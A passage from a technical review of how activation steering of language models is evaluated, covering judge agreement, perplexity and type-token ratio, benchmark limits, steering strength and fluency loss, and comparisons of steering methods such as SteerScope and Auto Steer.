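Macocco and colleagues ran a larger check with a different judge, OLMo2-32B-IT. They scored about 1,200 responses from the injection experiments themselves, without knowing which model or method had produced each one, and 200 from the removal experiments. They measured agreement with linearly weighted kappa:

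κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

A difference of two points counts twice as much as a difference of one. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

| Score | Kappa | Same score | One point apart | Two points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept injection | 0.78 | 992 | 141 | 55 |
| Fluency | 0.62 | 1,004 | 169 | 15 |
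| Instruction following | 0.46 | 817 | 326 | 45 |
| Concept removal | 0.86 | 172 | 28 | 0 |

On a shared set of 30 further examples, the researchers' agreement with one another averaged 0.82.

Fluency has a lower kappa than concept injection even though the judge and the researchers gave the same fluency score more often. Kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance, which is high when most texts receive the same score, such as a 2. The fluency kappa of 0.62 is less worrying than it looks because the judge and the researchers differed by two points in only 15 cases.

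Agreement on instruction following was low because in 176 cases the researchers gave a 1 and the judge gave a 2. Many of these responses expanded on the instruction without carrying it out. For example, when asked to "Explain a belief", a model defined the word "belief". Under the rubric, such responses should get a 1, so the judge misapplied it. Apart from these cases, agreement was close to that for the other scores. The judge was also generous overall, giving 72% of all responses the maximum for instruction following, which makes it hard to distinguish good methods from adequate ones.

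Agreement can be much higher. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), a panel of LLM judges rated responses for hallucination, sycophancy and refusal, and its scores correlated at 0.93 with human scores on 180 responses. Using several judges may have helped, and a refusal is probably easier to recognise than a faint trace of an arbitrary concept. Researchers who have validated a judge on one property still need to check it again before using it for another.

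### Perplexity and type-token ratio

Judging hundreds of thousands of responses with a large model is expensive, so many steering studies, including the original one on Linear AcT, have used perplexity to check that text stays fluent. Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)).

Perplexity is 4 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/4, and 50 if it gives every token a probability of 1/50. Macocco and colleagues calculated perplexity with a separate model, OLMo2-13B, because steering may distort the steered model's own probabilities.

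They found a rank correlation of 0 between perplexity and the judge's fluency scores. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures ranked everything in the same order, and −1 in the opposite order. The type-token ratio, a much cruder measure, had a correlation of 0.81 with those scores. It is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words.

Four of their examples help explain this. The perplexities in the table are theirs, and the type-token ratios come from counting the words, ignoring capitalization.

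| Text | Perplexity | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times over | 4.29 | 0.17 |
| Two plain sentences on the carrot as a root and a source of vitamin A | 5.15 | 0.58 |
| A fairy-tale sentence about a young rabbit | 17.47 | 0.90 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 0.86 |

The worst text has the lowest perplexity because, once a phrase has occurred a few times, a language model can predict the next repetition almost with certainty. The question about the carrot is well formed, but "carrot" is a surprising word after "the sound of the", and one surprising word raises the perplexity of such a short text a lot. Fine-tuned models also tended to have high perplexity because they wrote in a more original style. One of them, asked to describe a sound, wrote "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". Perplexity therefore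 can't distinguish good prose from endless repetition, which can both score low, or original writing from nonsense, which can both score high.

The type-token ratio works better because steered models often fail by repeating themselves. "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" has six different words out of ten, a ratio of 0.6. Repeating the sentence ten times gives 100 words but still six different ones, so the ratio falls to 0.06.

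Both correlations compare averages for 48 combinations of model and method, so they show how well a measure ranks those combinations, which is easier than identifying individual bad responses. The type-token ratio also falls as texts get longer, because words such as "the" recur, so it is only suitable for comparing texts of similar length. It also ignores word order, so "Carrot the sound is what of" has a perfect ratio of 1. Macocco and colleagues themselves doubt that the ratio will be sensitive enough for future methods, which may harm fluency in subtler ways than repetition.

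Measures that take little compute did well at detecting whether a concept appears. The researchers used a small model to turn the response and the concept's name into lists of numbers, then measured how similar the lists were. This similarity had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the judge's concept score. However, it has the same flaw as the judge, and scored the repeated "Carrots are carrot" higher (0.60) than the two plain sentences about carrots (0.54).

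When a method's responses were compared with one another in the same way, they became more alike as the method injected a concept more strongly. Scores for single responses cannot show this problem. Responses about the same thing will be similar, but part of the effect came from models that repeated the concept's name whatever the prompt.

### What multiple-choice tests can miss

To check general capability, researchers often run the steered model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Yang and colleagues, for example, give the model each question and compare the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers, without having it write any text.

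Suppose the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is B, and the unsteered model gives B a probability of 0.80 and each of the other three letters 0.05. After steering towards carrots, the model gives "carrot" a probability of 0.90, B 0.04, and each of the others 0.01. B is still the most probable of the four letters, so the steered model is scored as correct, even though it would most likely have started with "carrot" if it had written its own answer.

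Even a test in which the model writes its own answer letter covers only one token. In longer writing, the model builds on its own earlier output, so a small disturbance can grow, and one repetition makes another more likely. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) notes that steering in real use has to hold across a whole response. In *Ghost Hunt*, an experiment published on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues concluded that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers.

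Macocco and colleagues add that MMLU tests whether a model recognises facts, which has little to do with most goals of steering, such as changing style or persona. A model could retain all its knowledge of chemistry but no longer be able to write a readable paragraph about it.

The same gap affects tests of whether steering worked. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* tested published CAA vectors on two models. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice answers but did not increase refusal in written responses. The sycophancy vector did nothing useful on the original multiple-choice measure but made written responses more sycophantic. *How Far Can You Steer?* found that adding a hallucination vector and subtracting it both raised hallucination slightly in written responses, so the vector did not control whether hallucination rose or fell.

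MMLU detects some kinds of damage. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method for making Llama-3.3-70B more honest lowered its MMLU accuracy by 16 points, because the method also steered inputs that needed no correction. A large drop is therefore good evidence of harm, though an unchanged score is weak evidence that the model still writes well. The study also used AlpacaEval, which compares each steered response with the unsteered model's response to the same instruction. A win rate below 50% means steering made the responses worse.

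### A composite of eleven side effects

SteerScope, the evaluation suite Yang and colleagues built for their comparison, scores concept presence separately and combines eleven other measures into one number for side effects.

| Measure | What it covers | Range | Better | Scored from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Natural, well-formed text | 0–2 | Higher | Written text |
| Instruction relevance | Whether the response is on topic | 0–2 | Higher | Written text |
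| IFEval | Obeying instructions that a program can check | 0–1 | Higher | Written text |
| MATH | Answers to the easiest level of problems | 0–1 | Higher | Written text |
| MMLU | Knowledge | 0–1 | Higher | Answer probabilities |
| SuperGLUE | Language understanding, in eight tasks | 0–1 | Higher | Answer probabilities |
| TruthfulQA | Choosing a true answer over a false one | 0–1 | Higher | Answer probabilities |
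| BBQ, ambiguous | Social bias when the text does not settle the answer | 0–1 | Lower | Answer probabilities |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Social bias when the text does settle it | 0–1 | Lower | Answer probabilities |
| JailbreakBench, attack success | Share of harmful requests that get an unsafe response | 0–1 | Lower | Written text |
| JailbreakBench, false refusal | Share of harmless requests that the model refuses | 0–1 | Lower | Written text |

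For each measure, the researchers calculate how much worse the steered model is than the unsteered one, as a fraction of the measure's range:

d = (unsteered score − steered score) / range.

They reverse the subtraction where lower is better, so a positive d always means that steering did harm. After averaging each d over the concepts, they take

composite side effect = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₁) / 11.

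For example, if steering lowers fluency from 1.9 to 1.5, then d = (1.9 − 1.5) / 2 = 0.2, which adds 0.2 / 11, or about 0.018, to the composite. A composite of 0.10 means the eleven measures got worse by an average of 10% of their ranges.

A single figure for side effects can be plotted against concept presence as steering strength rises, but very different kinds of damage can produce the same figure. If fluency fell from 2 to 0 and nothing else changed, the composite would be only 0.09. In practice, some of the other measures based on written text would probably fall too, but five of the eleven measures use answer probabilities and might hardly move.

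When changes are added together, an improvement can also cancel out a harm. Suppose steering makes a model more cautious, so that its rate of unsafe responses to harmful requests falls by 30 percentage points and its rate of refusing harmless requests rises by 30 points. The two changes add up to zero, although users would notice the difference.

Equal weights also don't give each kind of damage equal influence. Guessing on a four-option test gives an accuracy of about 0.25, so a model that starts at 0.60 on MMLU can lose all the knowledge the test measures and still have a d of only 0.35. Fluency can fall across its whole range, for a d of nearly 1. The choice of measures also favors some concerns over others. Five of the eleven cover bias, truthfulness, jailbreaks or refusals, and only one covers prose quality, which would be an odd balance for someone steering a model to write fiction.

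Yang and colleagues tested whether their main result, that no steering method beat a prompt on both concept presence and side effects, depended on weighting the measures equally. They recalculated the composite score with a million random sets of weights, and the result held for more than 99.8% of them on both models. When they drew weights that heavily favored a few measures, it held for 89% of the sets on the smaller model and 92% on the larger.

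This strongly supports that one comparison, but it does not settle how the steering methods rank against each other. The rankings differed from measure to measure, especially on the smaller model. On the larger model, the ranking by false refusals correlated weakly or even negatively with most of the others, so a developer who chose a method by its composite score could end up with a chatbot that refuses harmless requests.

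## Steering strength and the loss of fluency

As a developer raises the steering strength α, the text usually changes little at first, then expresses the concept while staying readable, then deteriorates. Braun and colleagues saw this when they steered summaries towards a topic. Strengths between −1 and 1 had a small effect, strengths up to 2 made the topic clearly more prominent, and at 5 the text was so poor that even the topic scores fell. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model steered towards each of seven kinds of question. The score for the target kind rose with strength in every case, but the score for fluency and format fell at high strengths.

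### Thirteen models and eleven strengths

The summarisation study, which appeared in the Findings of the EACL conference in March 2026, covered thirteen models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 70 billion weights. The models summarised chat conversations in one sentence, news articles in three and scientific papers in ten. The researchers steered four properties (topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability) with difference-of-averages vectors, at eleven strengths from −5 to 5, and usually tested each setting on 250 documents.

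They also had an LLM judge, GPT-5 mini, rate a subset of the summaries from 0 to 1. The scores below are for readability steering, where a positive strength should make the text simpler.

| Strength | Fluency | Faithfulness to the source | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| −1.5 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| −1 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
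| 0 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

A strength of 0.5 made the summaries about as simple as they would get, and higher strengths only reduced quality. Steering could go further in the negative direction, where a strength of −1 lowered simplicity from 0.80 to 0.17 and fluency only from 0.98 to 0.94. Braun and colleagues report that quality falls sharply beyond a magnitude of 2, but the safe range for readability looks narrower, since fluency was already about 0.7 at 1.5 and below 0.5 at 2. They chose the layers by rule of thumb, so a developer who searched for the best layer might be able to steer more strongly before quality drops.

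The first serious fault to appear was invented facts that matched the steering target. Summarising an article without steering, Llama-3.2-1B wrote that the airline Finnair had faced criticism on social media after the loss of flight MH17 over Ukraine. When steered towards positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, it began its summary of the same article by writing that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers".

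The researchers counted contradictions of the source in 25 news summaries per setting, a sample small enough that the counts are rough. Steering the sentiment of Llama-3.2-1B raised the count from 4 to 10 at a strength of −1.5 and to 9 at 1.5. Steering its readability raised the count less, to 7 and 5 at the same strengths. This makes sense because making a summary of bad news cheerful requires changing its content, while simplifying a summary only requires changing its wording.

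At higher strengths, the models began repeating words associated with the vector. Toxicity steering caused this at the lowest strengths. Llama-3.1-8B's summaries became much worse above a strength of 1 but turned toxic only at 2 or more, so no strength made them toxic without also making them much worse. For an article on household energy bills, Llama-3.2-1B eventually repeated one swear word over and over. Strong steering away from toxicity also filled the text with the word "and". By contrast, sentiment steering at strengths up to 1.5 in either direction left Llama-3.1-8B's summaries about as close to the human-written ones as they were without steering.

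The vectors had little effect on the other properties until the text broke down, except that steering towards toxicity also made the sentiment more negative. Steering the sentiment did not noticeably change toxicity.

### Adding a prompt

A developer can use a lower steering strength when the prompt also asks for the desired output. Braun and colleagues measured sentiment on a scale from −1 to 1. When the prompt asked for a positive or negative summary, a strength of ±0.5 moved Gemma 12B's average sentiment to about ±0.5. Without that instruction, the same shift took a strength of about ±1.5.

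The researchers concluded that combining a prompt with moderate steering gives the best balance between control and text quality. The advantage comes from using a lower steering strength. At the same strength, the combination damaged the text more than steering alone did, particularly at strengths above 1, and its extra control over sentiment shrank as the strength rose.

Prompts alone barely affected quality, but in small models they gave weaker control than steering. For Llama-3.2-1B, the average sentiment was −0.08 with a neutral prompt, 0.27 with a prompt that asked for a positive summary, and 0.79 with steering at a strength of 2. In larger models, prompting and steering were about equally effective, so a prompt alone may be enough for a moderate change.

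### Why a few words take over

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed the effect of α mathematically. They studied a simplified language model in which each concept corresponds to its own set of tokens, and assumed that the model had learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. With a difference-of-averages vector, these assumptions lead to

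steered probability of a token ∝ (original probability) × e^(αM),

where M is the token's average log-probability after texts with the concept, minus its average log-probability after texts without it. The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the target concept is vegetables, and the model can write only three words. "Carrot" has M = 2 and an original probability of 0.01, "vegetable" has M = 1 and a probability of 0.09, and "train" has M = 0 and a probability of 0.90.

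| α | "carrot" | "vegetable" | "train" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

As steering gets stronger, "vegetable" becomes more likely at first, then less likely as "carrot" overtakes it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that most tokens rise and fall like this, and that tokens outside the concept peak at a lower strength than tokens within it. In a middle range, then, the output leans towards the concept and several words are still likely. Beyond that range, only the few tokens with the highest M remain likely, which would explain why steered text often ends in repetition.

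The peaks also depend on the prompt, so no single strength is best for every input. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), human ratings of comprehensibility varied widely at high strengths, and part of the variation seemed to come from the prompt.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues confirmed their predictions on eleven language models, though real concepts rarely match a fixed set of words. Their simplified model also has no layers after the point of steering, so repetition can arise even if no later layer malfunctions. However, the theory cannot explain damage that later layers cause.

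In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured control and damage separately in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For each question they used two prepared answers, one expressing the concept and the other its opposite. The ratio of the two answers' probabilities showed which one the model was more likely to give, and the sum showed how likely it was to give either. As strength increased, the logarithm of the ratio rose linearly at first, then levelled off. The sum was highest near zero strength and declined in both directions. This decline probably overstates the damage, because the sum also falls when the model gives a different but good answer.

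The researchers obtained similar curves when they fine-tuned the model and then scaled the change in its weights up or down, so the conflict between control and quality is not unique to steering.

### Activations outside the familiar range

The usual explanation for the damage to text is that strong steering takes activations outside the range they had during training. Xu and colleagues turned this explanation into a formula that fitted their curves closely. The fit is only modest support for it, since other explanations could predict curves of the same shape.

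*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that a prompt could produce. This holds at any steering strength, including mild ones that leave the text intact, so the loss of fluency must depend on how far steering moves the activation from those natural activations.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) gives more direct evidence, from questions such as "What is four days after Monday?". When a model arranges the days in a circle, a straight line from Monday to Friday crosses the inside of the circle, where no day lies. Steering along a curve fitted to the model's natural activations produced outputs much more like those of the unsteered model than steering along a straight line did. These were simple tasks with a known structure, and finding the right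 curve for a concept such as politeness would be much harder.

### Turning and lengthening

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. Suppose an activation has length 46.4, and the vector αv has length 13.6 and lies at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the new length is

√(46.4² + 13.6²) ≈ 48.4,

an increase of about 4%. The angle through which the activation turns is

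arctan(13.6 / 46.4) ≈ 16°.

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) describes the activation's direction with a concept score, the cosine of the angle between the activation and the concept's direction. The score ranges from −1 to 1. Here it rises from 0 to 13.6 / 48.4, or about 0.28.

| Length of the added vector | Turn | Increase in length | Concept score |
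|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6 | 16° | 4% | 0.28 |
| 27.2 | 30° | 16% | 0.51 |
| 46.4 | 45° | 41% | 0.71 |

According to *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), the steering vector often needs to be as long as the activation or longer, so the last row is not an extreme case.

Aparin and Gaintseva controlled the concept score and the activation's length separately to find out which change does the harm. They tested vectors for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven models, at a layer three quarters of the way through each model. For every token, they set the concept score to a fixed value, then multiplied the activation's length by a chosen factor.

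Damage was measured by the steered model's perplexity on 200 passages from Wikipedia, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. Repetition can make perplexity misleading when it is calculated on a model's own output, but not on fixed passages. In the table, a perplexity ratio of 2 means that perplexity was twice as high as without steering. The task gain is the average improvement in the target behaviour, in percentage points, with the length unchanged.

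| Concept score | Task gain | Perplexity ratio, 10% shorter | Perplexity ratio, same length | Perplexity ratio, 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 6.0 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 83.5 |

Turning the activation vector causes most of the loss of fluency. With the vector's length unchanged, the perplexity ratio rose from 1.10 to 151.8 as the concept score increased. A score of 0.3, close to the 0.28 in the worked case, gave most of the benefit. Raising the score from 0.3 to 0.5 added less than one percentage point to the benefit and more than quadrupled perplexity, and at 0.7 the benefit shrank.

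Extra length made the damage smaller. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest this is because an activation needs room for information other than the concept. If a developer sets the concept score to 0.7 and keeps the length fixed, the part of the activation at right angles to the concept can be only √(1 − 0.7²), or 71%, of the total length. Ordinary addition leaves that part unchanged and makes the activation longer. Their explanation fits the figures, but they did not test it directly.

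Length did not always matter. When the researchers added the same vector to every token, as in ordinary steering, restoring the activations' original length afterwards made little difference. This casts doubt on whether rotation methods such as *Angular Steering* (2025), which turn activations without changing their length, protect fluency simply by preserving length. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports better fluency after restoring the length, but its method also limits how far activations move along the concept's direction, so either step could explain the improvement.

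Another experiment supports the idea that steering does harm by disturbing other information in the activation. Aparin and Gaintseva kept the activation's length and concept score (how much it points towards the concept) fixed and rotated the rest of it by 0.2 radians, about 11°. Perplexity rose by a little over 20%.

### Outputs that become alike

A text can be fluent but nearly identical to the model's other outputs. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* because they wanted to use steered text as training data. Safety classifiers, which detect harmful or dishonest responses, need varied examples of such responses, and well-behaved models rarely produce them.

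The researchers steered two OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, towards toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and unfaithfulness to a source document. They used ten steering strengths and four ways of calculating the vector. They measured diversity across outputs by compressing each set of responses, because responses that share more phrases compress into a smaller file.

Diversity across outputs fell as steering strength rose in seven of the eight combinations of model and concept, with correlations as strong as −0.93. It increased only for sycophancy in the smaller model. The variety of words within each response fell less, and hardly changed for toxicity and unfaithfulness. Scoring responses one at a time would therefore not reveal the loss of diversity, nor the similarity between responses that Macocco and colleagues found under strong injection.

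Deshpande and colleagues then trained classifiers on the steered responses. They scored each classifier by how often it ranked a violating response above an acceptable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With CAA vectors for hallucination at every layer, the score fell from 0.99 at a strength of 0.4 to 0.65 at 0.7. Lost coherence, as well as lost diversity, probably contributed to this drop. Across the study, steered examples produced a better classifier than prompted examples in only 41 of 136 settings.

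### Larger and smaller models

Braun and colleagues found that larger models stayed more coherent and faithful at steering strengths that badly damaged smaller ones, and suggested that the larger models' additional layers dampen the disturbance. For example, sentiment steering at a strength of 1.5 raised the number of contradictions from 1 to 4 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 4 to 9 in Llama-3.2-1B.

Other results suggest that steering can harm larger models more. In Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments, at a concept score of 0.5 with the length unchanged, steering multiplied perplexity by 19.2 in the 70-billion-weight Llama model, compared with an average of 7.98 for all seven models. Deshpande and colleagues combined concept strength, coherence and diversity into one score. The smaller OLMo model scored significantly better in 8 of 16 comparisons, and the larger one in 2.

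The studies may disagree partly because they held different things constant. Braun and colleagues used the same values of α for every model, but α multiplies a vector calculated separately for each model. If that vector is shorter relative to the activations in a large model, the same α changes the activations less and does less damage. Aparin and Gaintseva set the concept score directly, which removes this difference. The number of steered layers also changes the effect of a given α, so a strength that works in one model or set-up needs testing again in another.

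## Scores on knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following benchmarks

A steered model can write fluently and still get more answers wrong. Researchers measure this loss by running steered models on the benchmarks they use to compare unsteered models. MMLU accuracy hardly changes in some studies and falls to the level of guessing in others.

### What each benchmark tests

MMLU mainly tests knowledge, in subjects from law to abstract algebra. SuperGLUE tests language understanding, for example with questions about whether one sentence follows from another. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions. MATH consists of competition problems that the model must solve in writing, and IFEval tests whether the model follows instructions such as using no commas or writing at least 300 words.

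Steering may affect these tests differently because their answers differ in length. A multiple-choice question needs a single prediction, while a MATH solution has many steps, and a mistake in any of them can make the final answer wrong. If steering gave each step a 2% chance of going wrong, a ten-step solution would fail about 18% of the time.

The effect on benchmark scores also depends on which concept is steered. A vector for bulleted lists could make a model break an instruction to write one paragraph without affecting its knowledge of chemistry. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering that made models judge arguments by their logical form rather than by how believable they sounded. This suppressed information about what the words meant. On a multilingual version of MMLU, scores in factual subjects fell sharply,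 while scores in formal logic were often less affected.

### Twenty-three methods on two models

The broadest comparison so far is SteerScope, which Yang and colleagues released in October 2026. It covers 19 activation steering methods, two kinds of prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning, all on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The researchers tested most of the steering methods at 14 strengths. They ran MMLU and TruthfulQA for 500 concepts, with 20 questions per concept from each benchmark. They used only 50 of the concepts for SuperGLUE, MATH and IFEval, which take more compute to run.

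The main baseline was a prompt. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote an instruction for each concept, and the researchers placed it before the user's request. No steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than this prompt without a larger composite side effect, which is the average loss over eleven measures. Some methods beat the prompt on individual measures. A-PSR, the version of PSR that steers every layer, raised the concept score by 1.20 points out of 2 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

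A further test with 50 concepts and English instructions measures how the text itself changes. Each method uses the strength that gave it the best overall score.

| Method | Concept gain, 2B | Relevance loss, 2B | Fluency loss, 2B | Concept gain, 9B | Relevance loss, 9B | Fluency loss, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
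| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 1.15 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| S-PSR | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| PCA | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
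| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

Relevance and fluency explain only a small part of A-PSR's composite side effect. On the larger model, their contribution would be about

(0.20/2 + 0.10/2) / 11 ≈ 0.014,

assuming that the two sets of concepts and instructions are comparable. For the composite to reach 0.12, the other nine measures must have worsened by about 13% of their ranges on average. These cover knowledge, reasoning, bias and safety, so someone who only read A-PSR's responses would miss most of the cost.

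### Learned and calculated directions

Methods that learn by gradient descent generally had a better trade-off than methods that calculate a direction from the activations, such as DiffMean and PCA. On Gemma-2-2B, LoReFT raised concept expression by 1.21 points and lowered fluency by 0.04, while DiffMean raised concept expression by 0.31 and lowered fluency by 0.26. Yang and colleagues suggest that training gives learned methods feedback on the task, whereas calculating an average does not limit the direction's other effects. They add that prompting can use the model's existing ability to follow instructions.

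Training a steering vector does not guarantee a good result. Using the weights of a linear probe as the vector raised concept expression by only 0.11 on the smaller model and 0.23 on the larger one. A probe gets no feedback on what the steered model writes, which may explain the small gains. But SSV, a single vector trained to make the example responses more probable, also did badly on the larger model, raising concept expression by 0.19 and lowering relevance by 0.70.

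A-PSR and LoReFT also steer several layers, while DiffMean steers one. S-PSR, the single-layer version of A-PSR, gained much less on Gemma-2-2B and lost over five times as much fluency. Some of the apparent benefit of learning may therefore come from steering more layers.

### When weak steering raises a score

Weak steering sometimes improved scores on the other measures. To find out why, Yang and colleagues reversed the vectors on Gemma-2-2B and ran MMLU again. If any slight disturbance helped, the reversed vectors should have helped too, but the gains disappeared or became losses. The researchers conclude that the steered concept and the tested ability are entangled. The gains may not mean that the model reasoned better, because a vector could also change how likely the model is to answer A or B, which would affect a multiple-choice score without affecting knowledge.

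It is hard to guess which concepts will interact. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours changed the others in three models. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the effect. Often, steering behaviour A strengthened B while steering B weakened A. The simple account of entanglement can't explain this asymmetry, because it predicts a shift proportional to W₁·W₂, which is the same in either order. The paper reports that another forecasting method could rank the side effects and predict their direction before any steering.

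### How far the SteerScope ranking applies

SteerScope ranks methods using two small models from the same family, both released in 2024, and applies all single-layer methods at layer 20. That layer is 77% of the way through Gemma-2-2B but only 48% of the way through Gemma-2-9B, so differences between the models could reflect the layer's relative depth as much as model size. For example, ReFT-r1's concept gain was 0.68 on the smaller model and 1.24 on the larger. The researchers chose layer 20 because earlier work on HyperSteer, FLAS and S-PSR had used it, but this choice may disadvantage methods that work best at other layers.

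The smaller model's scores may also understate the damage from steering. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model fails many of the harder questions even without steering, so it has fewer correct answers to lose.

The results also depend on the wording of the baseline prompt. The researchers also tried one fixed instruction, which told the model to include the concept even if it made no sense in the answer. On Gemma-2-9B, this instruction raised concept expression by 1.45, more than the tailored prompts did, but it lowered relevance by 0.51, compared with 0.04 for the tailored prompts. A-PSR raised concept expression almost as much as the fixed instruction and lowered relevance less than half as much.

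### Large losses from feature steering

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. A user describes a behaviour, such as being funny. The tool generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds the SAE features that separate them, and calculates how much to change each feature.

The researchers used 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, and 14 behaviours. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B had to write out their reasoning before answering. GPT-4o-mini then rated how well each response showed the behaviour and how coherent it was, both from 1 to 5.

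| Condition | Behaviour, 8B | Coherence, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Behaviour, 70B | Coherence, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| Prompt and Auto Steer | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer lowered accuracy by about 18 points on the smaller model and 12 on the larger. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting offers the best balance. But prompting barely changed the larger model's behaviour, raising the score from 3.09 to 3.11, so it is unsurprising that the model stayed accurate. The experiment does not show that a prompt could change behaviour as much as Auto Steer did without lowering accuracy.

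The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. Exam answers are already fairly diplomatic, and steering the 8B model to be diplomatic left accuracy at 60.8%. Steering it to be humorous reduced accuracy to 32.2%, and steering it to be educational reduced it to 24.7%, about chance level. With only 171 questions per behaviour, differences of a few points mean little, but these gaps are much larger.

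Some of the drop in accuracy may not reflect lost knowledge, because the researchers counted a response as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag, and incoherent responses often lacked one. They also tested only Auto Steer's default strength, which they suggest may have been too high for the smaller model. A weaker setting might have reduced accuracy less.

### Why studies disagree about MMLU

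Other researchers have found little damage. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), for example, reports changes in MMLU accuracy that were typically below 5%. Differences in how researchers steer and test models help explain the disagreement.

One difference is which tokens are steered. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to make models follow a supplied document when it contradicted what they had learned in training. They compared SPARE, an existing method that can change more than 50 SAE features in one layer, with their own method, KPI, which changed eight to ten features in total in the tests below. Both methods normally steer only the last token of the prompt, but the researchers also tried steering every token. The table gives accuracy on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school-level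 word problems that the model solves in writing.

| Benchmark and steering | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, none | 64.1 | 64.4 | 69.6 |
| MMLU, SPARE at last prompt token | 64.2 | 64.3 | 68.9 |
| MMLU, SPARE at every token | 24.2 | 30.1 | 23.0 |
| MMLU, KPI at every token | 63.3 | 62.5 | 67.1 |
| GSM8K, none | 38.2 | 40.9 | 62.6 |
| GSM8K, SPARE at last prompt token | 33.1 | 37.8 | 53.0 |
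| GSM8K, KPI at last prompt token | 35.7 | 37.8 | 61.0 |

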